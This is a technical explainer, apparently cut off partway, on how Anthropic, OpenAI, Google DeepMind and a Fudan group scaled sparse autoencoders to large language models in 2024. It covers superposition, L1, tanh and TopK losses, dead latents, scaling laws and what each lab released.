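# How AI Labs Scaled Sparse Autoencoders to Production Models in 2024

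## What a sparse autoencoder does and why labs wanted a larger one

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few items from a very long list. Researchers hope that each item corresponds to something a person can name, such as a language, a landmark or a kind of bug in computer code. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that examines the internal parts of neural networks to explain how they compute their outputs.

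Before 2024, published SAE results covered only small language models. In 2024, Anthropic trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, its mid-sized commercial model at the time. OpenAI trained one on GPT-4 that year, and Google DeepMind released several hundred for its open Gemma 2 models.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model processes text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. At every layer, it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called an *activation*. All the language models discussed here are transformers. Each layer of a transformer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which processes each token separately. Both blocks add their output to a running vector, the *residual stream*, which later layers use as input. The individual numbers inside an MLP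 block are its neurons.

Such a network is hard to interpret one neuron at a time, because the texts that make a neuron fire often have nothing in common. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The individual coordinates of the residual stream are even harder to interpret, because nothing in the design of a transformer makes them special. One could transform them with an invertible matrix and reverse the transformation in the weights that follow without changing the model's output.

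The usual explanation starts with the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network represents a property of its input, called a *feature*, as a direction in the space of activations. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) sets out this hypothesis at length. If two features are present with strengths 3 and 2, the activation is 3 times the first direction plus 2 times the second. The best-known evidence comes from word vectors, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a result close to "queen". The definition of a feature is not fully settled. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and used the last, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, though they acknowledged that it is slightly circular.

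*Superposition* is the further hypothesis that a model stores more features than it has dimensions. A space of n dimensions can hold only n exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. Features stored along almost perpendicular directions interfere with each other, so when one is active, others look slightly active too. This interference stays low if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because few are then active at once.

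Elhage and colleagues produced the effect in tiny networks that had to fit five features into two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. They said it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

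Bricken and colleagues spent a good deal of time trying to train models without superposition, going as far as models in which only one neuron could fire at once. The neurons were still polysemantic. To see why, suppose a model has one on/off neuron and faces four equally common situations, A to D, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts perfectly there but has to guess among three tokens elsewhere, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, about 0.69. Training minimises loss, so it produces the second, polysemantic neuron. The remaining option was to decompose the activations of a finished model.

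### How an SAE tries to undo superposition

An SAE leaves the model unchanged and learns, from a large sample of its activations, which directions the model might be using. The encoder turns an activation $x$, with $d$ numbers, into $n$ *latents*, where $n$ is usually much larger than $d$:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a latent is either off or on to some positive degree. The decoder then builds a copy of the activation from the latents that are on:

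$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i\, d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a column of the decoder's weight matrix and a direction in the model's activation space. The full set of these directions is the *dictionary*. Training adjusts all the weights and biases to make the following loss small, averaged over the sample:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{n} |f_i|$$

The squared difference is the *reconstruction error*. The sum after it is the L1 penalty, which increases with total latent activity and is weighted by λ. Researchers would prefer to limit the number of active latents, but a count changes in whole steps and gives gradient-based training no slope to follow, so they penalize the sum of the activations instead. The SAE could lower this penalty without becoming sparser by making $f_i$ small and $d_i$ long, so implementations either fix the length of each direction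 at one or multiply it into the penalty.

An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose a model's activations have three numbers, and an SAE has six latents, two per axis, pointing in opposite directions:

| Latent | Direction |
|---|---|
| French | (1, 0, 0) |
| Computer code | (−1, 0, 0) |
| Recipes | (0, 1, 0) |
| Sport | (0, −1, 0) |
| Legal language | (0, 0, 1) |
| Poetry | (0, 0, −1) |

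A token in a French match report gives the activation (3, −2, 0.1). If the encoder uses the same six directions and all biases are zero, ReLU sets the negative dot products to zero and leaves French at 3, sport at 2 and legal language at 0.1. Those three latents rebuild the activation with zero error. With λ at 0.4, the penalty is 0.4 × 5.1 = 2.04.

If every latent now has an encoder bias of −0.2, French drops to 2.8, sport drops to 1.8, and the trace of legal language, which was probably noise, switches off. The copy is (2.8, −1.8, 0). Its squared error is 0.09 and the penalty is 0.4 × 4.6 = 1.84, for a total of 1.93. This total is lower than without the bias, so training moves toward this version. The penalty has removed a faint latent, as intended, but it has also made the two correct latents weaker than they should be. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and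 colleagues, 2024), the OpenAI paper on GPT-4, gives this shrinkage as one reason for dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest latents, a rule called TopK.

In a real model, the SAE has to learn the directions without labels, and people name them afterwards. Recovering a long sparse vector from a short dense one is a hard mathematical problem called compressed sensing, and an SAE solves it only approximately. Bricken and colleagues deliberately chose a weak method because it can handle billions of examples, and because a stronger algorithm might recover features from the activations that the model itself cannot access.

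Anthropic's papers use "feature" both for a latent and for the property it is supposed to represent. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) makes a useful distinction between the two terms. A latent is a unit in the SAE, while a feature is something hypothesised to exist in the model, and whether a latent matches a feature has to be tested.

Those tests use several common measures. *L0* is the average number of latents active on a token (the token in the toy example has two after the bias is applied). Papers often divide the reconstruction error by the error of always predicting the mean activation, so 0 means a perfect copy and 1 means a copy no better than the mean. To measure *downstream loss*, researchers replace the real activation with the SAE's copy while the model runs and record the model's next-token prediction loss. A *dead latent* is one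 that has stopped activating; Anthropic and OpenAI both counted a latent as dead after 10 million tokens without activating.

To study what a latent means, which none of these measures shows, researchers use *automated interpretability*, in which a language model writes a description of a latent from sample texts and a model then tries to predict from the description where the latent will fire. They also use *steering*, in which they set a latent to an artificially high or low value and check whether the output changes as the latent's label suggests.

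### The starting point in 2023

Two groups published results in the autumn of 2023 that made sparse autoencoders (SAEs) look worth scaling up. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs on 8 billion MLP activations from a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. Their dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 latents, and they did most of their analysis on one with 4,096.

One of those latents fires on Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. No single neuron tracks Arabic script. To test more than hand-picked cases, a rater scored a random sample of latents and neurons, without knowing which was which, on how well a single explanation fitted each one. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater could not form a hypothesis, while the median latent scored 12,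 meaning that the rater had a confident and consistent one. Bricken and colleagues also trained a dictionary on a copy of the model with shuffled weights. Almost all the latents they could interpret in that dictionary fired on single tokens, which suggests that the richer latents in the original reflect something the model had learned, beyond patterns in the text.

With the 4,096-latent dictionary's imperfect copy in place, the model kept 79% of the benefit that the MLP layer brings to its predictions, compared with 94.5% for a dictionary of 131,072 latents. Larger dictionaries also drew finer distinctions. The smallest had one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. The 4,096-latent dictionary had three, including one that fired on base64 strings that decode to readable text, and a dictionary of 16,384 had many more. Bricken and colleagues named this *feature splitting*.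 It gave labs another reason to want larger dictionaries, though it also raised the possibility that there is no correct number of latents.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, working outside the large labs, trained sparse autoencoders on the residual streams of two open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, which have 70 million and 410 million parameters. The streams are 512 and 1,024 numbers wide, and the dictionaries ranged from half to eight times that width. A training run took under an hour on one graphics processor.

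The SAE latents in Pythia-70M scored higher on automated interpretability than the raw coordinates, random directions and two classical statistical decompositions. This advantage shrank with depth. By layer 4 the latents only matched the better of the classical methods, and in the last layer there was almost no gain. Replacing the activations at layer 2 with the SAE's reconstruction raised the model's perplexity (the exponential of its loss) from 25 to 40, a large increase for a single layer.

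Each paper partly makes up for the other's weaknesses. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged that a one-layer model is a favourable place to look for linear features, because a latent's effect on the output is close to linear. They pointed to the multilayer results of Cunningham and colleagues for reassurance, but those results included the declining scores and the damage to the model's predictions.

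### Whether it would scale, and whether it would help

*Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*, Anthropic's announcement of the 2023 work, optimistically described the main remaining obstacle as "engineering rather than science". The engineering was still daunting. Bricken and colleagues gave the example of an MLP layer with 10,000 neurons and a dictionary 100 times as large. That SAE would have a million latents, each with 10,000 encoder weights and 10,000 decoder weights, or about 20 billion parameters for one layer. Because many features are rare, it might also have to train on a substantial part of the model's own training text. They thought the SAE could plausibly take more compute to train than the model. Labs measure that compute in FLOPs, single arithmetic operations, and predict it with *scaling laws*, fitted curves that relate loss to compute, dictionary size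 or sparsity, but nobody had such curves for SAEs yet.

Another worry, which more compute would not fix, was that some features might not be single directions. If a model stores a property as a curved surface or a continuous family of directions, no finite list of directions describes it uniquely, and a larger dictionary may just keep splitting it into more pieces.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), Anthropic's paper on Claude 3 Sonnet, addresses whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) would work on a large model, or whether practical engineering or some fundamental difference in how large models operate would prevent it. OpenAI focused more on engineering. Gao and colleagues wrote that extreme sparsity makes SAEs hard to train, that earlier work had mostly used small SAEs on small models for this reason, and that they trained an SAE on GPT-4 to show that their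 recipe scales. OpenAI's announcement, *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), also explains that size mattered so much because a frontier model represents a huge number of concepts, and mapping them fully might take billions or even trillions of latents.

Even if the method scales, it remains open whether anyone can use the resulting dictionary to do something they could not do as well, and with less work, without it. The standard alternative is a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained on activations with labelled examples. Someone who wants to detect requests for help with weapons, for example, can collect a few hundred examples and fit a probe instead of searching millions of latents for the right one.

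An SAE can scale well without being useful. Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE with unlimited latents, only one of them active at a time, could reconstruct every activation perfectly by giving each its own latent. It would have ideal scores for error and sparsity but explain nothing. A smoothly falling loss curve is therefore evidence that training scales, but little evidence that the SAE is useful. Steering provides somewhat better evidence of usefulness, since it can show that a latent influences the model's behaviour, though without showing that it does so better than another tool would.

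The labs acknowledged this gap. Templeton and colleagues found latents that activate on deception and power-seeking, but warned that a model can represent deception without deceiving anyone. They said that many of these latents seem plausibly useful for safety, but that their work does not show that any are. OpenAI hoped to use its latents for monitoring and steering and said it planned to test this. Lieberum and colleagues listed validating SAEs and applying them to real-world tasks among the problems still to solve.

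Google DeepMind's SAEs were smaller than those of the other two labs, but they covered every layer of two open models, so people outside the company could work with the SAEs. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024), from a group centred on Fudan University in Shanghai, then did something similar for a model from Meta.

| Group | Model | Where in the model | Largest dictionary | Date | Released |
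|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | Residual stream, middle layer | 34 million latents | May 2024 | Paper, with browsable examples of latents |
| OpenAI: Gao and colleagues | GPT-4 | Residual stream, five-sixths of the way through | 16 million | June 2024 | Paper, training code, SAEs for the older GPT-2 small, viewer for GPT-2 small and GPT-4 latents |
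| Google DeepMind: Lieberum and colleagues | Gemma 2 (2B, 9B, 27B) | Every layer and sublayer of 2B and 9B; three layers of 27B | About 1 million, on selected layers | August 2024 | Weights of more than 400 SAEs under an open licence, tutorial, online demo |
| Fudan University: He and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Every layer and sublayer | 128,000 | October 2024 | Weights of 256 SAEs, training and visualisation tools |

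## Training dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic's paper on Claude 3 Sonnet came out in May 2024, about eight months after the company's results on a one-layer model. During that time, the team kept changing how it trained SAEs and described the changes in monthly notes, which it asked readers to treat like informal remarks at a lab meeting. The paper refers readers to the April issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) for most settings.

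### Choosing the activations

Templeton and colleagues chose to test the method on the version of Sonnet that customers were using at the time, released on 4 March 2024. This model had been finetuned to act as a chat assistant after its initial training on text. They said the method also works on the model before finetuning.

Anthropic collected activations from the residual stream halfway through the network. Its 2023 work had used the neurons of an MLP block, but the residual stream is narrower, so an SAE takes less compute to train and run. Anthropic chose the middle of the network because it expected to find abstract features there. The residual stream also offered some protection against a problem Anthropic calls *cross-layer superposition*.

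Ordinary superposition spreads a feature over several neurons in one layer, but a feature can also be spread across layers, because nothing in training confines it to one. For example, two neighbouring MLP blocks could each do part of the work of recognising that a passage is about tax law and add their partial results to the residual stream. An SAE trained on one block would receive only that block's part, while an SAE trained on the residual stream after both blocks would receive the sum. It would still miss anything that later layers add, so Templeton and colleagues described training on the residual stream as a partial way around the problem and said they did not know how to solve it.

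Five months later, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) took a more direct approach in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, training a single dictionary on the residual stream of all the layers of an 18-layer model. Most latents were strongest at one layer and faded before and after it, often gradually, and many were present in most of the network. This fits cross-layer superposition, though a model could also compute a feature in one layer and amplify it in the next. For the same total number of latents, the joint dictionary had a much lower loss than 18 separate SAEs. But at large compute budgets, it needed about twice as much compute to reach a given loss, so it would not have reduced the compute needed for the Sonnet project.

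The text that Templeton and colleagues ran through Sonnet resembled parts of its pretraining data and contained no images and no transcripts in the chat format used for finetuning. Sonnet is a chat model, so most of this text was unlike what it normally processes, and the SAEs may lack latents for behaviour that appears only in chat. Templeton and colleagues considered this limitation superficial, and two findings support that view. Many latents also fire on pictures of the thing they fire on in text, and one latent learned from written dialogue fires reliably on chat prompts. These findings don't show how many chat-specific features the SAEs missed.

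Before training, the team had to shuffle the activations, because an SAE can otherwise learn spurious patterns from their order. Shuffling is trivial when the data fit in memory. But by the time of the 2023 work, the data had grown to 100 billion activations, or 100 terabytes, according to Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024). Every shuffling job had to read all of it, which eventually took days.

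The replacement shuffles the data in passes. Each job reads its own share, shuffles it and splits it into, say, 100 files. The first files from all the jobs together hold the first hundredth of the final order, which still needs shuffling. If that hundredth fits in memory, one more shuffle is enough; otherwise, the jobs run another pass. With 100 gigabytes of memory per job, two passes can handle 10 terabytes and three can handle a petabyte. Anthropic did not say how much data it used for Sonnet.

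### Setting the loss

The team multiplied all activations by a single constant, chosen so that their average squared length equaled $d$, the width of the residual stream. Without this step, the effect of the penalty weight λ would depend on the scale of each model's activations. If one model's activations were ten times as long as another's, its squared error would be 100 times as large but its L1 penalty only ten times as large, so the same λ would have a tenth of the effect.

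The loss itself differs from the 2023 version in one respect:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i\,\lVert d_i \rVert_2$$

Bricken and colleagues had fixed the length of every decoder direction $d_i$ at one. For Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic let the lengths vary and made the penalty depend on them. It believed this was the most important change it had made since 2023. After training, the team rescaled the weights so that every direction had length one, which left the output unchanged.

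Templeton and colleagues set λ to 5. The April note includes results for other values on small models, which show what this setting controls. The following come from SAEs with 131,072 latents on the residual stream of a four-layer transformer:

| λ | Latents active per token | Normalised reconstruction error | Share of prediction loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82 | 0.10 | 96% |
| 5 | 33 | 0.16 | 90% |
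| 10 | 9 | 0.25 | 84% |

No value in the table is best on every measure. Because λ is part of the loss, losses at different values of λ are not comparable, so Anthropic could not choose λ by minimising the loss. The team instead picked the values whose latents it judged most useful in later analysis.

The remaining settings were fairly conventional. The April note recommends batches of 2,048 or 4,096 activations and about 200,000 training steps, or about 820 million activations with the larger batch. λ rises from zero to its final value over the first 5% of training, and the learning rate falls to zero over the last 20%. Anthropic generally adopted a change if it consistently lowered the loss by at least 1%, or if it simplified the setup and kept the loss roughly the same. The team had not tested every choice separately and thought some were probably unnecessary.

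### Choosing the size and length of a run

Every activation passes through the encoder and decoder weights of every latent, so training compute grows with the number of latents multiplied by the number of training steps. A fixed compute budget therefore allows either a large dictionary trained briefly or a smaller one trained for longer. A poor choice wastes a lot of compute in a run with tens of millions of latents, so Templeton and colleagues used smaller runs to find a good balance.

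Anthropic trained SAEs over a grid of latent counts and training steps, with all other settings fixed, and recorded which combination gave the lowest loss for each compute budget. The lowest loss fell approximately as a power law in compute. The best number of latents and the best number of steps also followed power laws, with the number of latents growing somewhat faster.

Because compute is the product of the number of latents and the number of training steps, their scaling exponents must add up to one. With hypothetical exponents of 0.55 for latents and 0.45 for steps, the best run at 100 times the compute would have 12.6 times as many latents and 7.9 times as many steps, so data per latent would fall by more than a third. Templeton and colleagues warned that the trend might change with more compute than they tested.

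As a simplification, the grid used one learning rate throughout. Anthropic's researchers then tried several learning rates at the best settings for different compute budgets and found that the best rate also fell roughly as a power law as the budget grew. For the large runs, they extrapolated this trend, tried a narrow range around the predicted value and kept the rate that gave the lowest loss. They used the scaling analysis to set the number of steps for the 34-million-latent run.

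The procedure depends on a lower loss indicating a better dictionary. Templeton and colleagues called the loss "a useful proxy" because, with λ at 5, dictionaries with low loss tended to have interpretable latents, fewer dead latents and better sparsity. But they said they had little confidence that it was the best proxy, and that it was unclear how to tell whether they had balanced error and sparsity correctly.

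The April note had already given some reason to doubt that the loss is a good measure of a dictionary's usefulness. In one case, the team trained half as many latents for twice as long, which takes the same amount of compute. The reconstruction error and the L1 term changed by less than 1%, so the loss was almost the same, but the number of active latents per token fell by 30%. The note also reports an earlier scaling study on a four-layer transformer and cautions that the link between loss and usefulness is imperfect and may break down at a large enough scale.

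Gao and colleagues raised a different objection. More latents make a low reconstruction error easier to achieve, so an error that falls as the dictionary grows does not show that the latents are better. They called this way of choosing a training run "arguably unprincipled" for SAEs. A language model's loss directly measures the predictions people want from it, whereas people want an SAE for its latents, and reconstruction is only a means of getting them. I think the objection is right, but it mainly undermines the loss as a measure of quality.

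 A scaling law can still show a lab how to reach a given loss for the least compute, and Anthropic used it for that.

### How many latents survived

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs. In all of them, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the copy captured at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The share of dead latents rose steeply with size. The last two columns below follow from the reported sizes and rounded shares:

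| Latents | Dead | Live latents | Increase in live latents over the previous run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | 1.03 million | |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% | 2.7 million | 2.7 times, for 4 times the size |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% | 11.7 million | 4.3 times, for 8 times the size |

The "34 million" in most accounts of the paper is the number of latents Anthropic trained, and nearly 22 million of them never activated on the test sample. With both increases in dictionary size, the number of live latents grew roughly as the 0.7 power of the size, so doubling the dictionary produced about 1.6 times as many. Three runs are too few to establish a scaling law, especially since they may also have differed in training length.

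The count of dead latents probably includes a few that work. A latent that fires on average once in 10 million tokens has a 37% chance of not firing in a sample of that size. For a latent that fires once in a million tokens, the chance is practically zero, so only latents that represent extremely rare things could be miscounted this way.

Most dead latents probably died early in training. A latent starts with a random direction, and as long as that direction is useless, both the error and the penalty push its activation down. Once it no longer fires on any input, ReLU passes no gradient back to it, so it cannot recover. The February issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reports evidence for this. In the widest dictionaries of 2023, most latents hardly ever fired, and their decoder directions were indistinguishable from random ones, which is consistent with their never having learned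 to represent anything.

Anthropic had tried to reduce the number of dead latents with ghost gradients, an extra loss term that trains them to predict the SAE's reconstruction error. This helped a lot on one-layer models but made little difference in initial tests on larger ones, and the team did not understand why. A bug had also applied ghost gradients to every latent at the start of training, and fixing it made the training loss worse. The March issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reports that several earlier tricks no longer brought meaningful gains after other improvements and bug fixes. By April the team had stopped using ghost gradients because fewer than 1% of latents were dead at the end of its runs. It also said it had scaled to single-digit millions of latents without issues.

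The 4-million-latent run on Sonnet, with 35% of its latents dead, does not fit that description well. The paper gives no cause and says only that better training might reduce the number. The April note does mention that the reconstruction error at the start of training rises with dictionary size, which might cause problems for very large dictionaries.

A short calculation shows why. The encoder starts as a transposed copy of the decoder, whose $n$ directions are random and have some length $c$. About half the latents are active at first, and on average their contributions add up to

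$$\hat{x} \approx \frac{n\,c^2}{2d}\,x$$

With $c$ at 0.1, the value the April note suggests for most cases, and a hypothetical width of 4,000, the first copy would be about 1.3 times the length of the activation for 1 million latents, 5 times for 4 million and 42 times for 34 million.

 

Such an oversized copy would sharply lower every active latent in the first training steps, which could leave many of them dead. Anthropic did not report this happening on Sonnet, and it may have chosen a smaller $c$ for the larger runs.

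Anthropic's later recipe, in the January issue of *Circuits Updates* (2025), does specify how to initialize the encoder. Larger dictionaries start with smaller encoder weights, and the initial biases let about 10,000 latents fire on each activation. A small additional penalty pushes latents that do not fire back towards firing. The team called this penalty extremely helpful against dead latents and thought the choice of initial biases was also important.

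### Shrinkage and the tanh penalty

The L1 penalty also weakens the latents that survive, as it did in the example of the French match report. Take a single latent whose direction has length one and whose correct strength is $a$. Training minimises

$$(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$$

and the minimum lies at $f = a - \lambda/2$. With λ at 5, the latent reads 2.5 too low whenever it is active. A true strength of 20 becomes 17.5, and a true strength of 5 becomes 2.5, so weak latents lose proportionally more. Anything below 2.5 disappears. When several overlapping latents are active the arithmetic is more complicated, but the penalty still pulls all of them down.

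Templeton and colleagues believed that this shrinkage significantly harmed their SAEs, regardless of how much compute they used or how many features the SAEs learned. A larger dictionary is trained with the same λ and therefore has the same bias.

Gao and colleagues measured shrinkage in their own SAEs. They kept the decoder and the set of active latents fixed and searched for the activation values that best reconstructed the input. These values were higher on average than the encoder's for SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, but not for TopK SAEs, which have no such penalty. Correcting the values improved the L1 SAEs but closed only part of their gap to TopK, so shrinkage cannot be the only disadvantage of the L1 penalty.

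Anthropic had tried to get rid of shrinkage before the Sonnet runs. The February note describes a penalty of the form

$$\frac{A}{B}\tanh(B f)$$

Near zero, the penalty has slope $A$, so it discourages weak activations just as an L1 penalty does. The curve flattens for strong activations, and at $Bf = 2$ the slope is only 7% of $A$. The penalty therefore barely shrinks the activation of a latent that is clearly on.

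SAEs trained with the tanh penalty did better on the usual measures, preserving more of the model's predictions for the same number of active latents, often by a wide margin. But their latents were much harder to interpret. Anthropic traced this to latents that fire very often, some on more than 10% of tokens. The team varied both constants over a wide range and tried several changes to the architecture, but none of this fixed the problem. One explanation was that L1 limits such latents because it also penalises strong activations. In its simplest form, this explanation implies that a strong enough tanh penalty would remove them too, but it did not. The team set the tanh penalty aside and trained the Sonnet SAEs with L1.

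In this episode, the standard measures improved while the latents became less useful, which is the clearest evidence in Anthropic's own work against relying on those measures. However, the company's verdict on tanh did not last. A month after the Sonnet paper, Anthropic compared its standard SAEs with TopK SAEs and with gated SAEs, which determine whether a latent is active separately from how strongly it activates. Both alternatives gave a much better trade-off between error and sparsity and produced more latents that fired often. An SAE with the L1 penalty and 38 active latents per token had 360 latents that fired on more than one in 1,000 tokens, while a TopK SAE with 50 active latents per token had 8,076.

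This time the team checked whether the frequent latents were a problem. Someone blindly scored 100 latents from the different SAEs and found no discernible difference in how consistent they were. With 100 latents active per token, dozens fired on more than 10% of tokens and seemed largely uninterpretable, but at high sparsity the frequent latents did not seem pathological. The team concluded that the tanh penalty may not have been as bad as it had thought, at least for large, very sparse dictionaries. The January 2025 recipe uses it again, together with JumpReLU, an activation function that sets a latent to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold. Anthropic had trained its best-known SAEs with an L1 penalty, and within a month it had good evidence against that choice.

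### What Anthropic withheld

Sonnet is proprietary, and Templeton and colleagues withheld some information for safety and competitive reasons. They did not report the model's size, left the units off certain plots and used a simplified tokenizer. The text examples they show for each latent come from two public datasets, The Pile and Common Crawl, instead of Anthropic's internal training data.

Not knowing the width of Sonnet's residual stream mainly makes it hard to estimate how much compute the SAEs took to train. If the stream were 4,000 numbers wide, the largest SAE would have about 268 billion encoder and decoder weights, and at 8,000 it would have twice as many. Outsiders also cannot calculate the number of latents per dimension, which is the usual way to compare dictionaries for different models.

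The paper also doesn't give the number of training steps or tokens for the three runs, which makes the dead latents hard to interpret. If the largest run was short for its size, more data might have made some of them activate, but if it was long, the method is the more likely cause. A plot without units can show that loss falls along a straight line on logarithmic axes, but readers can't use it to work out how much compute a run used or how closely the 34-million-latent run matched its forecast.

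Anthropic released neither Sonnet's weights nor the SAEs, so nobody outside the company can retrain a dictionary with a different λ or a better starting point and see whether the share of dead features falls. A commenter on *EIS XIII*, Casper's (2024) same-day review of the paper, pointed out that independent researchers could run some of the other experiments Casper wanted, but not the scaling experiment. They could apply the April recipe to open models, where every number is available, but a good result there would not settle what happened on Sonnet.

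## Making training scale predictably on GPT-4

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-4 on 6 June 2024, sixteen days after Anthropic's paper on Claude 3 Sonnet. OpenAI's largest SAE has half as many latents as Anthropic's, but a far smaller share of its latents are dead. Gao and colleagues also published more details that outsiders could check, including the number of training tokens, the fitted coefficients of a scaling law and the training code.

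The team ran many of the experiments behind their recipe on GPT-2 small, an open OpenAI model from 2019 with a residual stream 768 numbers wide. They did not repeat all of them on GPT-4, so parts of the recipe rest on evidence from a much smaller model.

### Preparing the activations

The GPT-4 activations come from the residual stream five-sixths of the way through the network. Gao and colleagues expected a layer near the end to contain many features without being specialised for predicting the next token. In GPT-2 small, early SAEs on the last layer had looked worse than SAEs on layer 8, so the team used layer 8 for later experiments on that model. Anthropic had used activations from the middle of Sonnet, so the two labs' dictionaries differ in the depth of the activations and in how they were trained.

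Anthropic multiplied all activations by one constant, which leaves long activations longer than short ones. OpenAI subtracted from each activation the mean of its own numbers and then scaled it to length one. Because the loss is a squared error, an activation ten times as long as another can count a hundred times as much. In most layers of GPT-2 small, the activation at the first token of a passage is more than ten times as long as the others. Without scaling to equal length, much of an SAE's training would go toward reconstructing first-token activations.

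The passages were only 64 tokens long, or roughly 50 English words. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that this may be too short to bring out GPT-4's most interesting behaviour. The short passages may also make reconstruction errors look smaller than they would be on ordinary documents. In GPT-2 small, later tokens in a passage are harder to reconstruct. The team thought this might be because their activations contain more features.

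### Keeping exactly k latents

OpenAI's SAE limits the number of active latents directly, using a rule that Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey proposed in 2013:

$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. The offset $b_{\text{pre}}$ is a learned vector that starts near the centre of a sample of activations. The main loss is the squared error, $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$, with no sparsity penalty.

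For the French match report, the encoder computed 3 for French, 2 for sport and 0.1 for legal language. With k at 2, TopK keeps the 3 and the 2 unchanged and drops the 0.1. The copy is (3, −2, 0), with a squared error of 0.01. The SAE with the L1 penalty had an error of 0.09 because it had weakened both correct latents. Weakening them would not lower a TopK SAE's loss, since how strongly a latent fires affects the loss only through the copy.

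TopK also makes experiments easier to compare. With an L1 penalty, a researcher sets the penalty weight λ and finds out after training how many latents are active. OpenAI tried five penalty weights and four learning rates for its ReLU baselines on GPT-2 small. With TopK, if k is 32, then 32 latents are active per token whatever the size of the dictionary, so a researcher can vary the size while holding sparsity fixed, which OpenAI's scaling laws depend on.

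At 32,768 latents, TopK gave a lower error than ReLU for the same number of active latents and did about as well as gated SAEs. Its advantage over ReLU grew with dictionary size. The ReLU baselines on GPT-4 were fairly close to the method used on Sonnet because they included two parts of Anthropic's April recipe, introducing the penalty gradually and leaving decoder lengths free. In Anthropic's June comparison, TopK did better than the standard SAEs even though Anthropic had put less work into tuning it.

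TopK also has drawbacks. It uses the same number of latents for a comma as for a dense technical term, and Gao and colleagues thought it would be better to fix only the average. An SAE can also overfit to the k it was trained with. In the first version of the paper, Gao and colleagues tested trained SAEs with other values of k. Allowing slightly more latents than in training reduced the error, but allowing many more made it substantially worse. Adding a second loss term, computed with 4k latents and weighted by one-eighth, fixed this but made results slightly worse at the original k.

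The method also breaks down if k is too large. In GPT-2 small, with k set to 512 and 768-dimensional activations, the SAEs learned many latents that fire on a large share of tokens and are noticeably harder to interpret. With that many active latents, an SAE can reconstruct activations well by learning the few hundred directions along which they vary most, much as principal component analysis does. It then gains little from learning rare, specific latents.

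### Keeping latents alive

Latents can still die without the penalty. In a TopK SAE, a latent that never ranks among the k largest receives no gradient from the main loss, so it cannot improve its rank. On GPT-2 small, with 2 million latents and k at 32, up to 90% of latents were dead when Gao and colleagues took no countermeasures. They found that two measures were mainly responsible for preventing this.

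The first is to start the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, up to a scaling factor, so that each latent initially reads the same direction it writes. The two sets of weights can then drift apart during training. A short calculation suggests why this helps. Take a single latent with strength $f$ and a decoder direction $d$ of length one, and let $x$ be the activation after subtracting the offset. The error with that latent on is

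$$\lVert x - f d \rVert_2^2 = \lVert x \rVert_2^2 - 2f\,(x \cdot d) + f^2$$

If the encoder reads the direction $d$, the latent fires when $x \cdot d$ is positive, and any strength up to twice $x \cdot d$ lowers the error. If the encoder instead reads a random direction unrelated to $d$, $x \cdot d$ is negative about half the time when the latent fires, and any positive strength then raises the error. Such a latent would mostly hurt the reconstruction, so training would suppress it.

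The second measure is an auxiliary loss, which the team called AuxK. During training, the code uses the 10-million-token rule to flag dead latents. For each activation, it then takes the error left by the main SAE, $e = x - \hat{x}$, and asks the dead latents to reconstruct it. Only the most strongly responding dead latents take part, usually a number close to half the width of the activation, such as 512 for GPT-2 small. If $\hat{e}$ is their combined output, the full loss is

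$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \tfrac{1}{32}\,\lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert_2^2$$

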